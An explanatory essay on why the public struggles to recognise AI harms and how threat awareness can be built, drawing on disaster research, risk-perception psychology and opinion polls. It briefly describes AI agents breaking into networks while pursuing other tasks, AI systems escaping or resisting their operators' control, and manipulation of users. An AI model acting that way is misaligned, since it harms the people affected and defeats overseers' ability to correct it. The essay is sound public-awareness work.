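# Why the public struggles to know which harms to watch for from advanced AI, and how threat awareness can be built

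## What it takes to recognise a threat, and why AI harms differ from military ones

Threat awareness is knowing that a harm is possible, how it comes about, what its signs are and what to do about it. This is different from worry. A person can worry about artificial intelligence (AI) every day and still be unable to name one sign that an AI harm had begun, while someone who has never thought about AI may hang up on a scam call. Most adults can picture a missile strike or an invasion, from films and the news if not from life. Many people worry about advanced AI, meaning systems that write, speak, plan and increasingly carry out tasks on computers by themselves, but can't picture the harm it might do. ChatGPT reached the public only in late 2022, and the harms that researchers now discuss are too varied for a single picture, ranging from a fraudulent phone call to human extinction.

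### Hazards, threats, harms and cues

Official bodies define "hazard" and "threat" differently. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) defines a hazard as a source or cause of harm or difficulty, such as a badly maintained storage tank. FEMA, the US disaster agency, uses the lexicon's definition of a threat as an occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to harm life, information, operations, the environment or property. According to a note in the lexicon, a threat is directed at a target and a hazard is not, but this fits badly with the definition of a threat, which also includes natural occurrences. Australia's definition of a threat is narrower and covers only sources of harm that are deliberate or have harmful intent, according to a collection of national definitions from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk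 office, counts factory explosions and chemical spills as hazards in its *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, but expressly excludes armed conflict.

Official vocabulary tends to separate accidents from hostile acts, but AI harms include both. A criminal who clones a voice is plainly a threat, while a chatbot that a lonely user comes to depend on is closer to an accident. AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a series of actions with little human direction, are harder to classify. An agent can break into a computer network in the course of some other task, in which case there is a target but perhaps no person who chose it. The loose everyday sense of "threat" covers all of these cases. It is also the most useful sense for public awareness, because the people affected seldom know whether anyone intended the harm.

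The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which presents the intergovernmental body's proposed definitions for AI, lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. An "AI hazard" is an event that could lead to one but has not yet done so.

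A harm pathway is the chain of steps from a cause, such as a misused or malfunctioning AI system, to damage to people. The DHS lexicon calls the hostile version an attack path, which may include recruiting people, watching the target, obtaining weapons and carrying out the attack. The lexicon also shows how to calculate the probability of damage from such a chain. In its made-up example, guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time and security equipment fails 30% of the time, so 3% of attempted attacks succeed (0.1 × 0.3). If the chance that anyone tries is 5%, the chance of damage by that route is 0.15%. The example also includes a natural disaster with a 20% chance, which accounts for nearly all the risk. The example shows that someone might notice and break the chain at any step, and that a harm pathway can exist without anyone intending harm.

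A cue is an observable sign that a harm is under way or near. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012), an account of how people respond to disasters, separates environmental cues (sights, smells, sounds) from social cues (what other people are doing) and warnings (messages that somebody sends). Hazards differ enormously in the environmental cues they give. A tornado has a funnel cloud and a roar. The sea may draw back from the shore before a tsunami, but people are likely to misread this. Ionising radiation gives no environmental cue.

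### Four levels of awareness

Awareness of a particular harm has four levels: having heard of it, being able to describe its pathway (the steps that would lead to someone getting hurt), recognising an instance when faced with one, and knowing what to do.

Disaster research gives reasons to doubt that each of these leads to the next. Lindell and Perry point out that information leads to the right protective action only if people receive it, heed it and understand it, and any of these can fail alone. They also draw on a theory of behaviour in which a person's attitude to a protective act predicts what they do better than their attitude to the danger. Someone with strong feelings about earthquakes, for example, may still not have bolted the bookcase to the wall. On Lindell and Perry's reading of the research, people who respond badly to disasters usually do so because of poor information rather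 than faulty thinking, and panic is rare.

Many people have heard of phone scams in which the caller clones a relative's voice from a short recording, describes an accident or an arrest, and asks for an immediate transfer of money. They may still not recognise a cloned voice when they hear one. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested a similar skill in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial tool and asked 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. Every listener knew that some voices would be fake and had just heard two examples of each kind, yet they identified the clones correctly only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing. Overall, listeners also labelled about a third of the real voices as fake, so simply being more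 suspicious would lead people to hang up on more genuine relatives.

A separate group of 304 listeners, who did not know that any of the voices might be artificial, heard clips in pairs and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real person and the other a clone of that person's voice, the typical listener answered "same person" in 83% of pairs. The figure was 11% for pairs of different people with similar voices, so the listeners were not just answering "same person" every time.

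The experiment used strangers' voices in clips averaging about five seconds. A mother knows her son's voice better, but she may also be frightened and on a bad line, and the experiment cannot show which matters more. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI voices had not come to seem more human than human ones, as AI-generated faces have in some research. Cloning tools have presumably improved since both studies.

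Knowing what to do can make up for not recognising a fake. If someone gets a call that sounds like a relative, hanging up and ringing the relative back on a number they already have protects them whether or not they can tell that the voice is fake.

### A missile attack and an intruding agent

An intrusion by an AI agent, of the kind that came to light in 2026, differs from a missile attack in every way that matters to someone trying to notice either.

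| | Missile attack | Intrusion by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A state or armed group | Software, with a company, a criminal or a state behind it, or an operator who never asked for an intrusion |
| With what intent | To destroy or coerce | Theft or sabotage if a person directed it; perhaps no hostile purpose if breaking in was a step towards another task |
| What is visible | Launch, flight, explosion | Log entries and network traffic that can resemble ordinary use |
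| Who gives the warning | Armed forces and civil-defence authorities, ideally before impact | The organisation that suffered the intrusion, or the AI's developer, often afterwards |
| What a citizen can do | Take shelter and follow instructions | Little at the time; later, change passwords and watch accounts |

The row on warnings probably matters most. Citizens rely on radar and satellites to detect missiles, and on a siren to warn them. Lindell and Perry note that the fastest warning channels often carry the least information. A siren carries almost none, but it works because people already know what it means and roughly where to go. The nearest equivalent for an AI intrusion is a company's notice, which may come weeks later and use terms most readers do not know. Disaster researchers have encountered the same problem with words like "millirem".

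AI threats are also harder to see because harmless and harmful uses look alike. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe that reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border in quantity, and that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose. AI has no such clear line between peaceful and harmful uses, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a neurotoxin, and a tool that writes business emails can also write propaganda.

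Comparing AI harms with a missile exaggerates how much they differ from geopolitical threats. States also break into computer networks and spread disinformation, and those attacks are just as hard for a citizen to see as AI harms. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call with a fake recording of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. A voter who picked up the phone had no way of knowing whether a consultant or a foreign intelligence service had placed the call.

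Even nuclear dangers can escape public notice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts how one officer's refusal kept a Soviet submarine near Cuba from launching a nuclear torpedo during the missile crisis of 1962. The public learned of it decades later.

States also use AI, so one event can fit both columns of the table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race between countries could speed up military AI, leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and raise the prospect of governments handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several nations have given assurances against this, though the paper expresses doubt that they settle the matter for every nuclear power. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, its closest ever, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans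 Might* attributes the move to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. It is therefore more useful to classify dangers by whether they come with a warning system people understand than by whether they involve AI or war. Missiles come with such a system, while state hacking and most AI harms do not.

### The main AI harms, and who could notice them first

Experts disagree about which AI harms matter most, but seven kinds come up repeatedly. Who could notice each one first depends on where its earliest signs appear, which is partly a matter of judgement.

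Among AI harms, fraud and impersonation come closest to being something a person can catch alone. A cloned voice, a fake video of a boss or an invented investment adviser has to reach the victim to work, so the victim is present when the deception either succeeds or fails.

A person who is manipulated by an AI or becomes emotionally dependent on one experiences the harm directly but is badly placed to recognise it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes manipulation as targeted or unwanted persuasion that changes how people behave. People who are successfully persuaded feel that they have changed their own minds. When a user starts to rely on a chatbot in place of other people, a friend or parent may well notice before the user does. Only the company that runs the chatbot could see that this is happening to thousands of users at once.

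Job loss is an unusual harm because workers feel it immediately but may never learn the cause. The employer knows whether it bought software instead of hiring. If employers just stop advertising some jobs, no one is dismissed, and the first trace appears in government statistics.

In a cyberattack, AI may find weaknesses in software, write the deceptive emails that let an intruder in, or carry out the whole attack. The targeted organisation's security staff are the most likely to notice. Customers find out when a service stops working or the organisation notifies them.

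An AI system could help a would-be attacker develop biological weapons by supplying expertise the attacker lacks. The early traces would be a conversation on the developer's servers and perhaps an order to a laboratory supplier. A developer or government could notice these before the public, whose first sign might be people falling ill. Klyman and Piliero note that many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and that removing their safeguards through further training is cheap. If an attacker ran such a model on a private machine, the developer would have no record of the conversation.

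AI could concentrate power by letting a government, a company or a small group do work that once needed many people's cooperation, and so escape the checks those people provided. Many of the steps towards this could be legal and even public. Officials, courts, employees and journalists are better placed than ordinary citizens to recognise their combined effect.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot easily be stopped or corrected. The developer would normally be the first to see signs of it, in tests and in records of what a system did, but may still miss them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists opacity among the dangers of AI, since modern systems are often black boxes whose behaviour surprises the people who built them.

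The public needs institutions to detect these last harms and biological weapons, much as people need an instrument to detect radiation. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* recommends outside audits, incident reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Klyman and Piliero suggest risk assessments before a company releases an advanced model, and advance notice between countries of large training runs. Citizens cannot inspect a model themselves, but they can ask whether such checks exist, whether someone independent carries them out, and whether a company that used to publish its results has stopped.

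If people are told that only institutions can see the danger from AI, they may stop doing things that do protect them, such as ringing back. Lindell and Perry cite research in which people who held the federal government chiefly responsible for dealing with earthquakes did less to prepare for them.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement is about priorities and doesn't claim that the dangers resemble each other. The press release's headline went further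 and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The statement was meant to raise awareness. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), described how hard it can be to voice concern about the most severe risks and offered the statement as a way to open up discussion. The statement suited that purpose, but its readers have only heard of the harm, because it gives no pathway to the harm and no cue to watch for. Bova (2023) reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks outlined several pathways, including bioweapons, in an email to another news outlet.

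In February 2024, Stanford security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nuclear winter is a better comparison for the dangers of AI than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities dims the sun and harvests fail far from any explosion, so most of the damage is indirect, uncertain and spread through systems people depend on. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack saw AI already causing this kind of harm through disinformation that breeds distrust and synthetic media that weaken a shared sense of what is real. They also thought the image of sudden war was itself harmful, because all-or-nothing thinking had driven some of the worst dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

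Kasirzadeh makes this idea more precise by distinguishing two hypotheses. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an AI catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system far more capable than people. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the usual distinction between "existential" risks (of extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future) and "social" risks such as fraud or surveillance is too sharp, because enough social harms could together cause an existential catastrophe.

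Others reject the nuclear comparison for different reasons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* presents AI as a general-purpose technology, too unlike a weapon for the analogy to guide policy. Klyman and Piliero also find the differences larger than the similarities. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, one of the differences they list, so people have no event to picture as they had Hiroshima after August 1945. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and defends the practice. Much of its value, Hatz argues, never depended on close likeness, because nuclear history supplies concepts and cautionary tales and makes ambitious proposals discussable. That is a fair defence of the analogy among researchers, but it is less useful for the public, who are likely to associate "nuclear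 war" with a flash and a bang and to wait for the same from AI.

The Stanford objection is mostly right about what to look out for. Fraud, dependence, job loss and the concentration of power are gradual or scattered, so someone waiting for a single terrible day would miss them. The objection applies much less well to an engineered pathogen or a sudden loss of control. The nuclear-winter image is also flawed, because a nuclear winter begins with explosions that nobody overlooks, whereas an accumulating AI catastrophe would have no such opening. There would be plenty of small cues, many of them visible to ordinary people, but none would look like the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so even a citizen who noticed every cue could not tell how close the collapse was.

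## How people judge a danger they have never experienced

Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people have to judge how likely or frightening one would be without memories to draw on. Psychologists and risk researchers have several theories of how people do this. Most date from the 1970s to the 1990s, when the unfamiliar dangers included nuclear power and food additives. Some explain how likely a danger seems and others how frightening it seems. An AI danger can seem likely without seeming frightening, or the reverse.

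### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things tend to come to mind more easily than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to think of. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 people chose first for most of them, since it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as their third letter. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

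When an event has never happened, people have no examples of it to draw on. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead judge how likely it is by trying to imagine a story that leads from the present to the event. If no plausible story comes to mind, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely, while one gripping story can make it seem probable. These stories tend to be simple, because people find it very hard to follow several causes that affect each other. Having one compelling story also makes it harder to think of others.

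Tversky and Kahneman offered all this as informed speculation, without an experiment. But they could point to a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about.

If people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can imagine it happening, films should make a robot uprising seem more likely, because they have already supplied the story. Tversky and Kahneman made the same observation about films in which an accident starts a nuclear war. Fewer people know a story about an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network. The rest have to invent the steps, and someone who gets stuck at the second step may take that as evidence that it can't happen. The slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many small harms make each other worse, should be even harder to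 believe.

People who struggle to imagine an event seem to judge it less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012), a book chapter based on their 1985 experiment, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues start from earlier findings that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. For instance, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who pictured themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later.

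Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Some imagined symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others tried to imagine harder ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made the disease seem more likely, but trying to imagine the hard ones made it seem less likely. A campaign that asks people to imagine an AI catastrophe without explaining how it would happen could therefore leave them less concerned than before.

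Later experiments suggest that imagining harm raises perceived risk for some dangers but not others. In *Affect-Laden Imagery and Risk Taking*, people who imagined the bad consequences of a risk felt more stress, which also showed in their blood pressure, and judged the risk to be higher. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists a 2021 study in which imagining a personal scenario raised older adults' perceived risk of spreading a virus. But in *A Terrible Future*, people who imagined a future terrorist attack rated the risk of terrorism no higher than people who had not imagined one. This may be because news coverage has already given everyone a clear picture of terrorism, so imagining an attack adds nothing.

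People can also find a danger easier to imagine happening to society than to themselves, or the reverse. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, a study of 840 people, the size of this gap depended on the type of climate disaster. AI harms probably vary in the same way. Most people can imagine losing their savings to fraud, but a concentration of power is easier to picture as something that happens to a country than to oneself.

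If the explanation for the terrorism result is right, a well-made picture should change more minds about AI than about missile strikes, which people can already picture. Theories of fear appeals try to explain when frightening messages also get people to act.

A detailed story can mislead experts too. In an experiment published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension to happen.

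This complicates efforts to build threat awareness. People need to know a harm pathway to know what to look for, but each added step makes the whole story less probable, though it may feel more probable. Someone who heard the attack in the DHS lexicon's example told as a story, with a dozing guard and a broken camera, could easily think the damage more likely than they did before.

### Naming the parts of a danger

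The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built support theory in 1994 around a related oddity: people give different probabilities to the same event depending on how someone describes it. In their theory, a person choosing between two descriptions, A and B, weighs how strong the evidence for each one seems. Tversky and Koehler called this strength the description's support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

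P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so a person who gives A a 20% chance gives B 80%. But breaking a description into named parts, which the theory calls unpacking, can raise its support. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, or makes ones they already had in mind more prominent.

Suppose that, for one person, "serious AI harm in the next ten years" has a support of 1 and "no serious AI harm" has a support of 4. That person puts the chance of serious harm at 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Then someone asks them about "serious AI harm, such as a crippling cyberattack, an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes its operators' control". If the three named harms have supports of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the total is 1.5, and the person's estimate rises to 1.5 / (1.5 + 4), or about 27%, even though they have received no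 new evidence that any of these things will happen.

The formula cannot show whether 27% is a better answer than the first one. The person may have given too low a figure at first because they forgot about disease, or too high a figure afterwards because three alarming examples were fresh in mind. Unpacking the other side would lower the figure again. If someone listed reasons serious harm might not happen, such as better computer security and working safety tests, and this raised the support for "no serious AI harm" from 4 to 6, the answer would return to 20% (1.5 / 7.5).

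Tversky and Koehler demonstrated the effect by asking students to separately estimate the chances that a death was due to heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause. These estimates added up to more than other students' single estimate for "natural causes". In an older experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found the reverse problem when they gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several important ones left out. People, including professional mechanics, barely noticed the gaps and gave too little probability to "all other problems". By the same logic, people are likely to give hardly any weight to an AI harm that nobody mentions.

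Unpacking can also lower an estimate when the examples named are unusual. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from a few uncommon diseases "or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. This fits what happened with the inflamed liver. A list of AI harms that starts with fraud and cyberattacks should make AI seem more dangerous, but one that starts with unfamiliar technical failures may make it seem less dangerous.

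### Dread, the unknown and the pull of benefits

People's response to a danger depends only partly on how likely it seems. Cars kill and injure far more people than nuclear power does, but nuclear power often feels less safe. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried to explain such differences by asking members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine scales. These included whether the risk is voluntary, whether it is new, whether skill or care can avert it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

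Researchers using this approach, called the psychometric paradigm, look for scales that rise and fall together. Fischhoff and colleagues found two main dimensions. "Dread" risks are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and later studies added a lack of control. "Unknown" risks are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them. Slovic's 1987 account added that unknown risks are hard to observe. By these criteria, AI should alarm people a good deal. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as a typical case of high novelty and low perceived control, both of which tend to go with higher perceived risk.

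*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. One group ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Another group did the same for benefits, and everyone then rated the items on the nine scales. The order of the risks had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Handguns had the highest average risk score at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, while motor vehicles scored 50.

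The two dimensions appeared again, and together they explained 60% of the differences in average perceived risk between the 30 items. Items that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, as one might expect, but items that scored higher on the unknown dimension seemed less risky. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, newer items were rated as riskier, but so were items whose dangers were well known to those exposed to them. These separate estimates are fragile because the nine scales overlap and there were only 30 items.

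The result also may not apply directly to AI. The items whose dangers were least known to the people exposed to them included food colouring and preservatives, which hardly anyone expects to die from, whereas some of AI's possible harms are catastrophic.

In 1978, nuclear power stood out on both the dread and unknown dimensions. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on the unknown dimension, but people still dreaded it more than anything else on the list. AI may go the same way, with years of everyday use making it less mysterious without making its worst possible harms any less frightening.

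A much larger study, *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), casts doubt on the neat split into dread and the unknown. It collected ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, in a data set called the Basel Risk Norms. One dimension, closely related to dread, accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Being new or unknown did not form a clear second dimension and was at least as closely related to the first.

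The nine scales together still predicted 82% of the differences in average perceived risk between the 1,004 sources. Hussain and colleagues then tried a statistical model built on word association, in which people hear a word and reply with the first words they think of. It predicted 75% by itself, and adding it to the nine scales raised the total to 91%. So a risk seems large partly because of what its name brings to mind, which the standard questions don't capture.

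The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long argued that the psychometric paradigm explains much less than its supporters claim. According to *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, the paradigm leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, novelty has little effect, and researchers have not measured dread properly. Trust in the science also matters more than trust in the organisations in charge.

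The figures of 60% and 82% describe averages, so they are weaker evidence against Sjöberg than they seem. Averaging removes the disagreements between people and leaves mostly the differences between hazards. Defenders can fairly reply that the original question was why people in general fear nuclear power more than bicycles. But such figures can't explain why one person worries about AI and their neighbour doesn't, and Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaging hides variation and probably makes people look more consistent than they are. The 1978 data also support Sjöberg's point about novelty. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, the newness of a risk had almost no correlation with how large people thought it was (0.05).

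Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next ten years and asked 1,100 German adults to rate 15 each on how likely the development was, how risky and how useful it would be, and whether it was good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for the overall judgement. The three developments rated riskiest were criminals misusing AI (+68), AI supervising people's private lives (+67) and AI determining warfare (+66).

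Perceived benefit and perceived risk together explained about 96% of the differences in how good or bad the 71 developments seemed, with benefit weighted more heavily (about 0.7) than risk (about 0.5). This may help explain why people who find AI risky can still welcome particular uses of it. How risky people found a development was not significantly related to how likely they thought it was.

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The experts saw less risk (+19) and more benefit (+15) than the public did. When the researchers compared individuals rather than statements, risk had about half as much weight as benefit for the public and a third as much for the experts. The researchers recruited this small group of experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, so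 the experts' answers can't serve as a standard of accuracy.

The public also thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. This suggests that people don't always dismiss dangers without precedent. The availability heuristic may explain the first two results, because both dangers have been film plots for decades and people don't have to imagine them from scratch.

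None of these ratings measure threat awareness. A person can give criminal misuse of AI the highest rating without being able to describe one such crime. Whether they can describe one is a question for mental-models research, which studies how people think a danger works. A survey in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) comes closer to measuring awareness. People first rate their concern about 12 named AI risks, then judge the risk of ten realistic AI applications whose descriptions don't name the risks. Someone who says they are very worried about privacy but sees nothing wrong with an app that records everything they do has failed to recognize the harm they worry about.

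### How other people shape a risk

Most people hear about a new danger from somebody else. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, to describe what happens as the news spreads. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on signals from an accident or a warning, strengthening some and weakening others. The public's reaction can then have effects far beyond the original event, such as a loss of trust or new rules for a whole industry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a standard example, killed nobody at the plant but hardened opposition to nuclear power across the country.

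In this framework, the amount of damage can matter less than what people think the event means. People learn nothing new about cars from another crash, but a small accident in a technology that few people understand can look like the first of many. A minor AI failure that seems to reveal something about AI in general could therefore get much more attention than a larger loss spread across thousands of fraud victims.

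Research reviewed by Brauner and colleagues suggests that some amplification has already happened. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) found that newspapers covered AI more, and more negatively, after ChatGPT launched. Neri and Cozman (2019) argue that experts who speak publicly can amplify fears of existential threats that are based on expert debate rather than an actual disaster. Amplifying these fears isn't necessarily a mistake, since the public can only learn about an unprecedented danger in advance if someone describes it.

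Kasperson's framework can explain almost any outcome, which is its weakness. If the public reacts strongly, the explanation is that someone amplified the risk, and if it doesn't, that someone played it down. The 1988 paper proposed a way to organise research and didn't report an experiment that could have proved the framework wrong.

The theory of cultural cognition makes predictions that are easier to test. It grew out of work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people's stable views of how society should work shape how they judge dangers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* infers from this that someone who worries about one class of technology is likely to worry about related ones too.

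In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the idea with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), because most Americans knew little or nothing about it. Some participants received no information, and others read a short, balanced account of possible risks and benefits. Without information, people with different values had similar opinions. After reading the account, people who favoured individual freedom and traditional hierarchies became more convinced of the benefits, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more worried about the risks.

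A neutral leaflet about AI could do the same. But Kahan and colleagues measured opinions about whether the risks outweighed the benefits, not whether readers could recognise a harm or knew what to do about it. Two people who disagree about regulating AI can both learn to hang up and ring a relative back. Such practical advice gives readers less reason to take sides than a general verdict on whether AI is dangerous does.

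### Misjudging fast growth

These theories mostly assume that a danger stays the same while people form a view of it, but AI is changing quickly, and people are bad at judging fast growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that was rising exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor each year, and asked them to predict later values. Most predictions were far too low. Researchers now call this error exponential growth bias.

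Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar error two years earlier. They gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. People who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on typically answered 512, while those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on typically answered 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people work out the first few steps and extrapolate from there, so they underestimate how quickly the product grows.

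Suppose an AI system's ability on some measure doubles every six months. After three years and six doublings, it will be 64 times its starting value. Someone who saw only the first six months and projected a straight line would expect 7 times. A harm can spread the same way. If a new AI fraud has reached 1% of households and doubles every month, it will reach 8% after three months and 64% after six. A warning would do the most good at 1%, but at that point many people won't know anyone who has fallen for the fraud. It will seem rare because few examples come to mind, and its growth will seem slow because the numbers are still small.

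Joris Lammers and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans underestimated how fast COVID-19 infections were growing in the early weeks of the pandemic, and that correcting this error made people more willing to support social distancing. This is encouraging for anyone trying to explain a fast-moving danger, although infections are much easier to count than AI harms.

The bias only misleads people when growth is exponential, and exponential growth never lasts forever. Doubling a system's abilities also may not double the damage it does, because defences may improve and people may not use the new abilities. Someone who has just learned about exponential growth could make the opposite mistake and assume that every rising trend will end in disaster.

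### Where the theories conflict

These theories conflict most sharply over unfamiliar dangers. According to the psychometric paradigm, people should find a danger more frightening when it is new and poorly understood. But if Tversky and Kahneman are right about availability, people who can't think how a danger would happen should judge it unlikely.

The evidence on whether familiarity with AI makes people see less risk in it is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues (2024) in which familiarity and trust lowered the perceived risk of AI built for specific tasks. In their own German survey, people who felt better prepared to use AI also saw less risk in it, though the relationship was weak. But Lee and colleagues (2024), cited in the Brauner team's comparison with experts, found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks, as did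 people with more education and more interest in politics. Familiarity can mean knowing that a chatbot is easy to use or knowing how it can go wrong, and there is no reason to expect both kinds to have the same effect.

Much of the conflict disappears if fearing a danger is separate from judging it likely. A person can be uneasy about AI because it is new and hard to control, yet think each particular harm unlikely because they can't picture how it would happen. The German survey is consistent with this, since the developments people thought likely were not reliably the ones they thought risky. This separation would also explain how someone can worry about AI without being able to say what worries them.

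The theories still make different predictions about what happens when somebody explains a harm pathway. The explanation makes the harm easier to imagine and names its parts, so the availability account and support theory predict that it will seem more likely. The explanation also makes the harm less mysterious, so it should be less frightening according to the psychometric paradigm, unless the details are dreadful enough to outweigh this. If Kahan and colleagues are right, the result will also depend on the reader's values. An experiment that measured only worry could find no change even in readers who had learned what to look for.

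## What opinion surveys show about fears of AI, war and other threats

Most of the evidence on public fear of AI comes from opinion polls, which usually measure how worried people are or how likely they think a harm is. Several polls came out in September and October 2026, after current and former staff of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. In three of them, the headline figures for fear of human extinction ranged from 33% to 73%. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the difference probably comes from differences in the questions.

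### Four polls on extinction

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Quinnipiac asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival; 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported a sample of 1,202 people.

In an online poll for the news outlet Politico, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The majority in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combines all three groups.

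In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos gave people a list of possible effects of AI's growth. Of those polled, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%).

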